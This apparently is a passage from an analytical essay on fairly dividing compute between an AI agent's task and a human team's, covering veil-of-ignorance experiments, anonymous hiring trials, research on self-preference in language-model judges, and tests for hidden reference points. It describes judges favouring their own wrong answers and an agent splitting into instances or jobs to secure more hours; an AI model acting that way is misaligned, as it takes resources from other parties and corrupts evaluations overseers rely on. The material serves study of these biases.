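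For one month of processor hours, Harsanyi seems to me to have the better argument, provided that a point is worth the same on either task. Getting 60 points instead of 66.7 is disappointing but not intolerable, and Rawls meant his principles for a society's main institutions. (*Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether those include even private companies.) The stakes would be higher if the team's task failed altogether below 65 points. But Harsanyi would count that failure too, so the largest total would then come from giving the team exactly 65 points and the agent 70, which is close to Rawls's answer.

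Neither aim gives the team the 70 points it had before. A veil that hides everyone's holdings also hides any claim based on them. The operator could add a note that 70% of the bill had come from task B, and a fair-minded agent might then settle on 60 points for A and 70 for B. But those average 65, so an agent that cared only about its own prospects would ignore the note.

### What people choose behind a veil

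Both men predicted what reasonable people would choose, and researchers have tested those predictions. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran one of the best-known early experiments. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents, describes the original design. University students in 34 groups of five ranked four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average with a limit on inequality.

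The students then practised individually, with money at stake, before the group phase. In each of four rounds, a student picked a principle, and a random draw placed the student in one of five income classes. Each class had a fixed probability between 5% and 50%, but the students didn't know the exact figures, so their position was closer to the ignorance Rawls described than to Harsanyi's equal chances.

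Frohlich and his colleagues found support for a compromise that guarantees a minimum and maximizes above it. In the compute case, somebody would have to set that minimum. A floor of 60 points leaves the division at 80 and 60, a floor of 65 changes it to 70 and 65, and a floor of 66.7 makes the tasks equal. People who agree on the compromise can therefore still disagree about which division to choose, anywhere between the first two rows of the table above.

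Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, applied the veil to AI assistants in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would add to the harvest. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while others learned it afterwards. The other three players were computer programs, although most participants believed they were people.

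In the first four studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high in the first study, and 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest, which had about 890 participants each. (Odds 2.6 times as high would raise a 40% chance to about 63%.) The researchers then moved participants to a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst off and now stood to gain by switching. Of these, 66% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their field.

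Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to fairness rather than fear of a bad field. By their measure, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing, and may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, where participants knew they were playing with bots and had no other person to be fair to.

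The fifth study kept the bar charts of the results but replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B". The veil then had no statistically significant effect on choices, though with only 196 participants the analysis could have missed a modest one. Still, the original wording had given participants a benchmark by directing attention to players who were disadvantaged "at the start of the round", and with only the bar charts they had to find their own.

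The experiment's design also fixed several things that the compute case leaves open. Nobody owned the assistant, and participants could redistribute its help but not the fields. Participants also couldn't vote for equal help or a guaranteed minimum. The researchers suggest testing ownership and both of those voting options, but not redistribution of the fields. The design also limited who could count as the worst off, which in the tree game was whichever of four players had the sparsest fields. Iason Gabriel, one of the study's authors, had proposed using the veil to choose principles for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He noted that a strong version of concern for the worst off would require AI to benefit the poorest people in the world before it counted as aligned.

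Other veil experiments have produced results closer to Harsanyi's view. In a 2019 article, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman asked people what they would want if they didn't know which of the people affected by a dilemma they would be. The participants later made more utilitarian choices, such as saving more lives at the expense of fewer. Most of these dilemmas set a larger number of people against a smaller number, while the tree game set players with good fields against players with bad ones. Hiding people's positions made them more impartial in both settings, but the choices they then made seem to have depended on the problem.

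### Anonymous job applications in France

A recruiter usually has no personal stake in an application, but may favour people of the same sex, age or background. Employers who remove applicants' names and other personal details take away the easiest way to do this, without needing anyone to imagine being someone else.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011), in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*, report a large trial run with the French public employment service between November 2009 and November 2010. It covered firms with more than 50 employees that were filling jobs of more than three months. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, 62% of the firms invited took part, 1,005 in all. For each vacancy, an adviser at the employment service preselected applicants, and a lottery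 determined whether the firm received ordinary CVs or versions without names, addresses, ages, photographs and similar details. The advisers arranged the interviews for anonymous applicants, so firms learned who they were only on meeting them. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants.

| Applicants | Chance of an interview with names | Chance of an interview without names |
|---|---|---|
| Women, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
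| Men, when the recruiter was a man | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |
| People from immigrant families or deprived areas | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Everyone else | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

The first two rows show that blinding stopped recruiters from favouring their own sex. When names were visible, male recruiters strongly favoured men, and women recruiters favoured women to a smaller extent. Without names, both preferences reversed. These effects offset each other across recruiters, so women gained nothing on average.

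The last two rows show that, to the researchers' surprise, hiding the names more than halved the chances of applicants from immigrant families or deprived areas, the people the policy was mainly meant to help. The gap between these applicants and others grew by 10.7 percentage points in interview rates and 3.7 points in hiring rates.

### How hiding a name can hurt

In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Resumes* (2014), Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is that the firms had volunteered. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* notes that when participating firms could see names, they were twice as likely to interview minority applicants as firms that stayed out. Hiding the names stopped firms that wanted to help these applicants from doing so. According to the 2011 report, however, this probably doesn't explain the whole result.

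The other explanation is that removing names and addresses kept recruiters from making allowances for gaps in employment. Such gaps were more common among minority applicants, and the participating firms had treated them more leniently when they knew whose they were. A year without work is weaker evidence against an applicant who lives where jobs are scarce.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen without prejudice. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large, and half of each group are good workers. Jobs are scarce where the first group lives, so 40% of its good workers and 50% of its weak ones have a year missing from their CVs. In the second group, the figures are 5% and 25%. A recruiter who can see the group will calculate that an applicant with a missing year has a 44% chance of being a good worker if they come from the first group and a 17% chance if they come from the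 second. A recruiter who can't see the group will calculate 37.5% for both.

If a recruiter interviews anyone with at least a 40% chance of being good, everyone in the first group gets an interview when names are visible. When names are hidden, the group's applicants with a missing year don't get interviews, and they include 40% of its good workers. Nothing changes for the second group, whose applicants with a missing year aren't interviewed in either case. The recruiter uses the same cut-off for everyone and doesn't care which group they come from. But when the group is hidden, the recruiter has to interpret a missing year the same way on every CV, although the two groups built up their records under unequal conditions.

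Hiding names may do less harm when everyone produces the work under the same conditions. American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1970s and 1980s. *Going blind to see more clearly* (Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues, 2017) cites a well-known study according to which the screens made women 25% to 40% more likely to be selected, though critics have since questioned how firm the study's statistics are. In principle, a jury behind a screen hears candidates play in the same hall on the same day, whereas a CV describes years that applicants spent in very different places.

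### The Australian trial and its two benchmarks

Hiscox and colleagues ran a trial with more than 2,100 public servants from 14 Australian agencies. Each read 16 invented CVs for a senior post and shortlisted five. One group saw no names. The other two groups saw the same CVs with the same surnames, but candidates who were men in one group were women in the other. The CVs included three names associated with ethnic minorities and one candidate identified as Indigenous.

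Women were 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted when their names were shown, and men were 3.2% less likely. Both differences were statistically significant. The largest effect, 22.2%, was for the Indigenous woman, the only individual minority candidate whose result was statistically significant. The reviewers knew they were in a study and not filling a real post, so they may have been more generous than usual. Excluding the few who might have guessed the study's purpose didn't change the results.

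Missing years can't explain these figures, because each CV had the same contents in every version. The reviewers were willing to give women and some minority candidates a small advantage, and hiding the names prevented them from doing so.

Whether it is good to prevent this depends on the benchmark, and Hiscox and colleagues use two. They measure discrimination by comparing shortlists made with names to those made without, so any difference counts as favouring someone. But they advise caution about hiding names because it could set back efforts to bring more women and minorities into senior posts, which is a benchmark based on who holds the posts. Women made up 59% of the public service in 2016 but 42.9% of its most senior officers. The same results could be a reason to remove names if judged only by the first benchmark, since doing so would end a bias against men.

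Later trials have been more encouraging about anonymity. Radboud University reports on a Dutch study of more than 7,000 applicants between 2015 and 2018. Before the employer changed its procedures, applicants without a migration background were twice as likely to get an interview as those with one. It introduced anonymous applications in 2016 and standardized online forms later. The university describes the results as convincing signs that more objective procedures work. Besides hiding names, standardized forms require someone to decide which facts about an applicant count.

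Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) studied a City of Helsinki scheme in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*. They conclude that anonymity can be effective against discrimination, at least when managers don't choose whether to take part. They think self-selection by managers may explain why some earlier studies got different results. That fits the French trial, where volunteers were unusually willing to interview minority applicants. Hiding names should help most where recruiters would otherwise use them to discriminate, but firms that discriminate have little reason to volunteer.

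A blind agent dividing processor hours could make the same mistake as the French recruiters. Suppose the points are based on each task's past output, and fast hours are worth only 40 points to the team's task because the team never had enough of them to adapt its code. Someone who knew this history might give that figure less weight or let the team run a test first. An agent that sees only "task B, fast hours, 40 points" has no reason to do either, so it gives the fast hours to task A.

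## Language-model judges that cannot see who wrote what

Developers often ask language models to judge text, and the verdicts can allocate things, as a schedule allocates hours. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) mention judges that rank models on benchmarks and judges that supply the reward in training. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above comparable output by others. On a benchmark, it gives the judge wins that its rivals should have had. In training, it can reward a wrong answer and make the model more likely to repeat it. Mahbub and Feng also worry that a model checking for cheating may miss cases in its own output.

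In the compute case, suppose the operator gives all the month's hours to the task with the better-written proposal. The agent wrote one of the two proposals and also judges them. The winning task gets 100 points and the other gets none, so for each percentage point added to the agent's chance of winning, its task gains one point on average and the team loses one.

### Recognizing an answer without its name

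Even if the operator removes the names from the proposals, the wording may show the judge who wrote them. The evidence that models recognize their own writing is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognize their own text, and that this ability correlated with a preference for it. Laine and colleagues found recognition clearly above chance in only some models. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent recognition, because the models they tested picked the answer they judged best.

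Mahbub and Feng tested whether disguising a judge's own answer would make the judge favor it less. They gave five models multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each model chose an option and explained why. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, with no names attached. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and dropped any pair on which the judge changed its verdict. They also kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so that every verdict could be scored. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer 73% of the time, but its answer was the right one only 66% of the time. Weaker models picked their own answers less often than those answers were right.

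The researchers then had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges recognized their own answers less often and were less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. For example, when GPT-OSS 20B had answered wrongly, it picked the rival's correct answer 28% of the time before the edit and 31% after. Human raters saw no difference in quality between the original and edited answers. The edits also affected judges much less when they compared two other models' answers, so lower quality probably doesn't explain the result.

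Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and self-preference went up, when they should have fallen even further if familiar wording were the whole cause. Their explanation is that the judge could no longer tell the answers apart by style, so it picked the one it agreed with, which was its own.

Style still had some influence. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the researchers attached an explanation written by the judge to it.

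Blinding a model judge is harder than putting a musician behind a screen, because the operator can't hide what an answer claims from the model that has to judge it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating self-preference completely would require separating a judge's verdicts from its beliefs about what is correct. A judge that backs its own wrong answer because it believes it may be making an honest mistake. Whether the verdict counts as self-favouring depends on what we compare it with.

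### Another model's wrong answer as a baseline

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compare the same verdicts with two reference points. The first is an *oracle*, a source of verdicts that the researchers treat as correct. The oracle is an answer key or a set of tests for mathematics and code, and one or more outside models for more open-ended tasks.

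Let *A* be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, according to the oracle. Let *W* be the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to win, and *L* the average probability when it deserves to lose. The judge's overall bias is its average vote for itself minus the share of wins it deserves, which works out as

bias = (1 − *A*)*L* − *A*(1 − *W*).

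The first term is undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the second is deserved credit it withholds from them. For example, if *A* is 60%, *L* is 50% and *W* is 90%, the bias is 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points. If *W* were only two thirds, the terms would cancel to give zero bias, even though the judge would still back half of its inferior answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on *L*.

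The oracle would never vote for the inferior answer, so by that standard all of *L* is self-favouring. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, so it might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

To find out, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the same correct rival and asked the judge again. If *s* is the probability that the judge votes for a wrong answer over that rival, the excess that remains is

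average of [*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)].

They call this comparison the *evaluator quality baseline*. The table shows how it changes the figures for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of mathematics problems.

| Reference point | Expected vote for the wrong answer | Qwen's vote for its own wrong answer | Self-favouring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle's verdict | 0% | 54.1% | 54.1 points |
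| Qwen's vote for other models' wrong answers | 34.1% | 54.1% | 20.0 points |

(The 34.1% is the difference between two reported figures.) Qwen had only 20 wrong answers to test, but the remaining 20 points are statistically significant.

Suppose the agent judges proposals in the same way. In months when the team's proposal is better, the agent's task gets an average of 54 points that an oracle would have given to the team. The team loses all 54, although by the second standard only 20 of them are self-favouring, because the agent would have given the other 34 to anyone's inferior proposal.

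Roytburg and colleagues applied the second baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 evaluation pairs. It accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured against an oracle. In 44% of the experiments, no bias remained or the judge was harder on its own answers. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

These averages can hide large differences between models. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, but Qwen's was only 63%, and several models had reductions of over 100% because they voted for other models' wrong answers more readily than for their own. The second baseline can also change which judge looks worst. On coding problems, Qwen2.5-72B had the third-lowest self-preference of eleven models against the oracle, but the highest after the correction.

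The correction works only if the substitute answer is about as good as the judge's own. If both answers are wrong but the judge's own is much more convincing, the judge might prefer it for that reason. The researchers checked this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. They report that the overall conclusions held, but some estimates for individual models changed considerably. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average excess was 4 points with all substitutes and 13 points with this narrower group.

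It also matters which models count as "self", just as it matters whether several instances of an agent count as one party. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time, for a closely related model's 48% of the time, and for an unrelated model's 35% of the time. Its excess is 2 percentage points with the related model as the substitute and 15 with the unrelated one. Roytburg and colleagues found that leaving out related models made little difference to their results.

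Some judges also favour answers from other models in their family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that judges ranked answers from their own model family more favourably than outside judges did, by about as much as they favoured their own answers. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters gave its own family a win rate 2.78 percentage points below the average from other judges.

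### Judging choices instead of prose

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in wording by having judges rate selections from a fixed list instead of text that models had written for the experiment. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as events or characters, from a list of 200. Each model then rated all 300 selections three times without knowing who had made them, for a total of 9,000 blind runs. They rated originality, coherence and two other qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

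Even without distinctive wording, the selections contained clues to which model had made them. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the others identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the classifier had the source of every other selection, while a judge received one selection at a time, so a judge may not be able to use the same clues.

At first, several judges seemed to favour or disfavour their own selections. The table shows the five with statistically significant gaps.

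| Judge | Average for its own | Average for others' | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.88 | 3.79 | +1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.78 | 4.92 | +0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.01 | 3.50 | +0.51 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.68 | 4.35 | −0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3.75 | 4.65 | −0.90 |

These gaps measure bias only if every model's selections were equally good, and they probably weren't, because nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how well each model's selections score overall. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.18 points across all ten judges and 0.003 points with two judges excluded.

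They excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 because these judges barely distinguished between selections. On each quality, at least 81% of their ratings fell on two adjacent scores. A judge like this can look self-favouring without rating its own selections differently. Suppose it gives everything 5.5, while the other judges rate its selections a point below average. Relative to them, it appears to favour itself by a point, even though it gives every selection the same score.

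Excluding such judges makes sense when asking whether models respond to authorship. But if a flat rating lets the judge's weak entry tie with a better one, whoever wrote the better entry is worse off, so someone studying how prizes are distributed would have reason to keep both judges in.

An average near zero also doesn't show that every judge is impartial. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, but it varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points.

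### What a label changes

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections with similar blind scores, one made by the judge and one by another model. The judge rated every selection under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", and repeated each rating three times.

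Selections scored about 4.9 on average under the first label and 4.5 under the second. The scores hardly depended on who had actually made the selections. The next table shows how four judges' labeled scores differed from their unlabeled ones.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
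| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Chae and colleagues report that, overall, judges inflate scores for their own work and deflate scores for others'. They classify Claude as boosting its own selections and GPT-5.5 as penalizing other models'. But the scores under the two authorship labels differ by almost the same amount for both judges, 0.30 points for Claude and 0.32 for GPT-5.5, so the classification depends on treating the blind score as neutral.

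That choice makes sense if the alternative to using labels is omitting them, but a judge that sees no label may still respond as though the work came from a person, another model or itself. If GPT-5.5 is as generous to unlabelled work as it is to its own, the same figures could mean that it overrates everything except work labelled as another model's. Llama's scores fell under both labels, which suggests that adding any label can change a score. The difference between the labels shows that attribution matters, but not which score is correct.

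The researchers found a similar effect with research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, found that revealing which model had written each medical answer reduced self-preference by about 8%, possibly because the judge also responded to the models' reputations. Chae and colleagues' labels named no model. Hiding names wouldn't have removed the bias in the medical study.

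### An equal split between equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

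Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own both times. They also had it compare pairs of other models' answers, designated one answer in each pair as the target, and counted how often it picked the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second.

LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74.1% of the time and the target 43.4% of the time, for a bias of +30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias in the other direction, at −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, 17 had a statistically significant bias, eight towards their own answers and nine towards other models'.

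Yang and colleagues intend the second rate to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can't do this as they define it. Each pair of other models' answers appears twice in the definition, with a different answer as the target each time. If the judge picks the same answer in both orders, it picks the target in exactly one of the two cases. The second rate is therefore half the rate at which the judge makes consistent choices, whatever its preferences are.

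Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and its own answers are always the longest. It then picks its own answer 100% of the time. The method's reference point is an equal split of consistent choices between equally good answers, or 50%, so the judge's measured bias is 50 points. But the judge would have favoured a long answer by anyone. Under this method, any taste that happens to benefit the judge counts as self-preference.

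The method also depends on which answers the benchmark judges rate as equal in quality, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Claude's result could mean that it underrates its own answers or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate them. To check the method, the researchers had three experts group answers by quality in a sample chosen to be difficult. The experts' groups agreed with the automated method on 79.8% of pairs. This reasonably supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the benchmark judges are fair to each of the 20 models.

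### Choosing between the reference points

A judge can respond to an answer's merits alone, or to its own tastes, and still seem to favour itself under these methods.

| Study | What counts as neutral | What else could look like self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mahbub and Feng | The correct answer wins | Making the same mistake when answering and when judging |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The judge treats its own wrong answers like other models' | Writing more convincing wrong answers |
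| Chae and colleagues, without labels | Ratings reflect the judge's strictness and each model's overall standing | Giving everything the same score |
| Chae and colleagues, with labels | The score without a label | Reacting to the presence of a label |
| Yang and colleagues | Equally good answers win equally often | A general taste that suits the judge's own answers |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Outside judges' ranking of the same answer | Disagreeing with the outside judges about quality |

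The best reason to prefer a reference point is that it fits the decision someone has to make. If the team complains that it lost hours it deserved, the right comparison is with the correct verdict, provided there is a reliable way to establish it. It doesn't matter to the team whether the agent recognized its own proposal or misunderstood both. The same comparison suits training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer does harm whatever led the judge to prefer it.

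Roytburg and colleagues' second baseline is the right one for estimating whether better blinding would help. An agent that judges like Qwen would give 34 of its 54 undeserved points to an inferior proposal whoever wrote it, so even perfect anonymity would probably remove only about 20. The paraphrasing experiment suggests that anonymity might not remove even those, since an agent may prefer a proposal because it agrees with its content.

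When there is no answer key, a panel of outside judges is usually the practical choice of reference. Agreement among the judges isn't enough to make the panel a good reference, because models can share preferences and mistakes. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. The panel would be better justified if experts sided with it when it disagreed with the judge under suspicion.

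Whether an operator should have the agent step aside depends on who would replace it. If an outside judge would pick the agent's proposal 40% of the time when the team's is better, replacing the agent would save the team about 14 points in those months. If the only available replacement would make that mistake 60% of the time, the team would do better to let the agent judge its own proposal.

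## Testing a procedure for a hidden reference point

A single run of a procedure doesn't show which features of the case the result depended on. To find the reference point, an auditor can run the same procedure on altered versions of the case and see which alterations change the outcome. The unaltered compute case is a good place to start, because six versions of divide-and-choose, recusal and blinding already give the agent's task anywhere from 30 to 83.3 points.

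### Six outcomes measured from three references

| Procedure | Agent's task | Team's task | Against the status quo (30) | Against an equal split (50) | Against the largest total (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cuts by its own values | 50 | 75 | +20 | 0 | −30 |
| Agent cuts by the team's values | 83.3 | 50 | +53.3 | +33.3 | +3.3 |
| Recusal, present schedule continues | 30 | 70 | 0 | −20 | −50 |
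| Recusal, standing rule splits equally | 50 | 50 | +20 | 0 | −30 |
| Blind agent seeks the largest total | 80 | 60 | +50 | +30 | 0 |
| Blind agent seeks the largest smaller share | 66.7 | 66.7 | +36.7 | +16.7 | −13.3 |

A positive number in the last three columns is the amount by which the outcome favours the agent's task. (After a recusal, the outcome can favour the agent although the agent hasn't favoured itself.)

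Five of the six outcomes favour the agent's task when measured from the status quo, three when measured from an equal split, and one when measured from the largest total. The verdict depends on the reference for four of the outcomes. The exceptions are the informed cut, which favours the agent's task under all three references, and continuing the present schedule, which favours it under none.

These verdicts don't show who loses. The honest cut gives the agent's task 20 points more than the status quo and the team's task 5 more. Someone who measures from the status quo has to call this self-favouring, even though the team gains too. The blind agent that protects the smaller share gains 36.7 points over the status quo, and the team loses only 3.3. With an equal split, the agent gains 20 and the team loses 20. An auditor who ranked these two by the agent's gain alone would put the equal split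 first, which is the wrong order for a team worried about its own hours.

### Changing one feature at a time

The next table gives the agent's points when an auditor changes one feature of the case and reruns four of the procedures.

| Change | Agent cuts by its own values | Present schedule continues | Blind, largest total | Blind, largest smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 80 | 66.7 |
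| Both tasks have the agent's values | 50 | 30 | Anything from 0 to 100 | 50 |
| Agent and team exchange roles | 83.3 | 30 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Agent and team exchange holdings | 50 | 70 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Agent counts as four parties | At least 80 | 30 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Team's points triple | 50 | 30 | 0 | 90 |

A useful first test is to give both tasks the same values, so that neither side can gain by trading fast hours for slow ones. Only 100 points are available, and how a procedure divides them shows how it weighs the parties' claims. Divide-and-choose gives each side 50, while the ten-pile variant for a team with a 70% claim gives 30 and 70. An agent that maximizes the total has no reason to prefer any division, because they all add up to 100. The result then depends on a tie-breaking rule that perhaps nobody thought about, such as giving each hour to the first task on the list.

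Leaving the reports blank is a harsher version of this test, since somebody has to decide what a blank report means. In the three-party impartial rule, an operator could treat each blank report as an opinion that the other two parties deserve equal amounts, which would give everyone a third, or could hold back all the hours.

Exchanging the roles shows how much a role is worth. When the team cuts honestly instead of the agent, the agent's task gains 33.3 points, although both roles guarantee half. If values aren't additive, even the guarantees can differ. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example in which Ann and Bob must share ten units of something, such as hours of an activity, and can't throw any away. Ann scores *x*(12 − *x*) from *x* units, and Bob scores *x*(*x* − 6). If Ann cuts, she makes two piles of five, which gives her 35 and Bob −5. If Bob cuts, he puts all ten units in one pile,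 which Ann takes, so she scores 20 and he scores zero. Both are safer as the cutter, even if they know nothing about each other.

With blinding, swapping who owns which task should not change the scores. If task A gets 80 points when it belongs to the agent but fewer when it belongs to the team, the agent has probably recognized its own task.

An auditor can test how far a procedure protects the status quo by swapping the holdings, so that the agent's task starts with 70% and the team's with 30%. If the rules protect a fraction *p* of existing holdings and split the rest equally, the swap raises the agent's result by 40*p* points. An auditor who sees it rise from 40 to 60 can work out that the rules protect half of the holdings, even if nobody has said so. Nash's bargaining formula protects no holdings directly, but if present holdings are the fallbacks, the swap raises the agent's result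 from 45 to 80.

To split a party in divide-and-choose, the auditor needs a version for more than two people. Bogomolnaia and Moulin describe one that Kuhn published in 1967. With three parties, Ann makes three piles that she values equally, and Bob and Charles each say which piles they would accept. If Bob and Charles can each take a different pile they accept, they do, and Ann gets the last one. If both will accept only the same pile, Ann takes one of the others, and Bob and Charles split the rest by ordinary divide-and-choose. With additive values, each of *n* parties can secure 1/*n* of the pool. Four instances of the agent and one team make five parties, so the four instances can together secure 80 points for the agent's task.

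Splitting can also help when a procedure sets the order of jobs. Suppose the agent's job takes six hours, the team's takes four, and the machine runs the shortest job first. The agent has to wait ten hours for its result. If it submits two three-hour jobs instead, both run first and it waits only six. *Proportional scheduling, split-proofness, and merge-proofness* (Moulin, 2008) explains that running the longest job first rewards merging jobs instead, and that every rule without randomness is vulnerable to splitting, merging or both.

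Moulin's remedy is to choose the job that runs last at random, with probabilities proportional to length, then repeat the draw among the remaining jobs. In the example, the agent then waits 8.4 hours on average whether it submits one job or two. But splitting raises the team's average wait from 6.4 hours to about 7.4, so an auditor should check the other party's result too. *On Scheduling Fees to Prevent Merging, Splitting, and Transferring of Jobs* proves that no system of cash transfers prevents both splitting and merging when a server runs the shortest jobs first and can't identify their owners.

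An auditor can test whether a procedure compares one party's points with the other's by tripling the team's points. The results of the honest cut and the present schedule stay the same because neither makes that comparison. With a blind agent, the result for the agent's own task falls if the agent maximizes the total and rises if it protects the smaller share. Either change shows that somebody has chosen a common scale, and the direction shows what the agent is trying to maximize.

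If a stand-in decides, the auditor can give the same case to other people or models. Results of 30 from one, 50 from another and 80 from a third would show that the reference point comes from the stand-in. Matching results are harder to interpret, because the stand-ins may share a preference. The auditor can test whether the wording produced the agreement by reversing the order of the options, or by asking whether to keep the schedule instead of whether to change it.

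A procedure doesn't pass these tests just because its result stays the same. A rule that gives every hour to the agent's task would be grossly unfair, yet changing the values, holdings or units wouldn't affect its result. An auditor would notice the problem by swapping the names of the two tasks. The tests show what a result depends on, but people still have to decide whether it should depend on that.

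### Bostrom and Ord's reversal test

Exchanging the holdings shows that a procedure depends on the status quo, but not whether people have a good reason to defend the status quo. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest a way to find out. They study *status quo bias*, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group was used to much more reliable service than the other, and most customers in each group chose to keep what they had. In the group with more reliable service, 60.2% kept it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% kept their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

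The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall. We then ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also make things worse. If it would, the present value must be a local optimum, meaning that it is better than any nearby value. Few values of a continuous quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the person has to explain why it is, and that if the person can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

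Suppose the operator of the machines wants as much useful work as possible but refuses to move a tenth of the fast hours from the team's task to the agent's. The move would add 8 points to the agent's task and take 4 from the team's, so the total would rise by 4. Moving a tenth the other way would lower the total by 4. If the operator objects to both moves, the total can't be the reason for both objections.

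The test would work less well on the team. A team that wants more hours will oppose the first move and welcome the second, so its answers won't suggest status quo bias, but only because it is looking after its own interests. It makes more sense to put the question to the operator or a stand-in.

Bostrom and Ord's main subject is whether safely raising human intelligence would have good consequences, but some of the reasons they consider for keeping the status quo also apply to dividing hours. One is the disruption of changing over. The United States might reasonably keep its customary units even if the metric system is better, and a team that has booked its month around 70% of the machines has a similar argument. But the disruption happens once, while the benefit may continue. If rescheduling loses 20 points and the new schedule adds 4 points a month, the gains make up for the loss in five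 months. Risk is another possible reason if the likely gain is small and the possible loss is large.

Equality is a special case because, as Bostrom and Ord note, moving someone at a society's average level of welfare up or down makes the society less equal, so their position is a local optimum for equality. An operator who defends a schedule of equal shares can therefore object to changes in both directions. An operator who wants shares to match payments can defend a split of 30% and 70% in the same way if the team paid 70% of the bill. Under the test, both operators have to state their reference allocation, but the test doesn't show which allocation is better.

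A second version, the *double reversal test*, accounts for transition costs and risk. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence, and that people use a permanent therapy to cancel its effect. Years later the chemical disappears, so intelligence will rise unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take that as strong evidence that the therapy would have been worth using even without the chemical.

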